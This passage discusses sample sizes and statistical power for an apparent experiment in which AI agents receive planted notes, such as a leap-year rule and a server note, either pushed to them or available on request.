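The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. By the usual formula, about 20 independent runs per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 50%, while a difference between 50% and 60% requires nearly 390. Repeating one job isn't enough to support a general conclusion. Khatri calculated that a study of 17 tasks with three repeats would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and that adding tasks helps far more than adding repeats. So the experiment needs many different jobs, each with its own pair of planted notes.

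The tester should also record whether agents in the search-on-request condition search at all. If they rarely do, push will outperform search-on-request for the leap-year rule as well as the server note. A reminder to search might then fix the problem for the leap-year rule but not for the server note.
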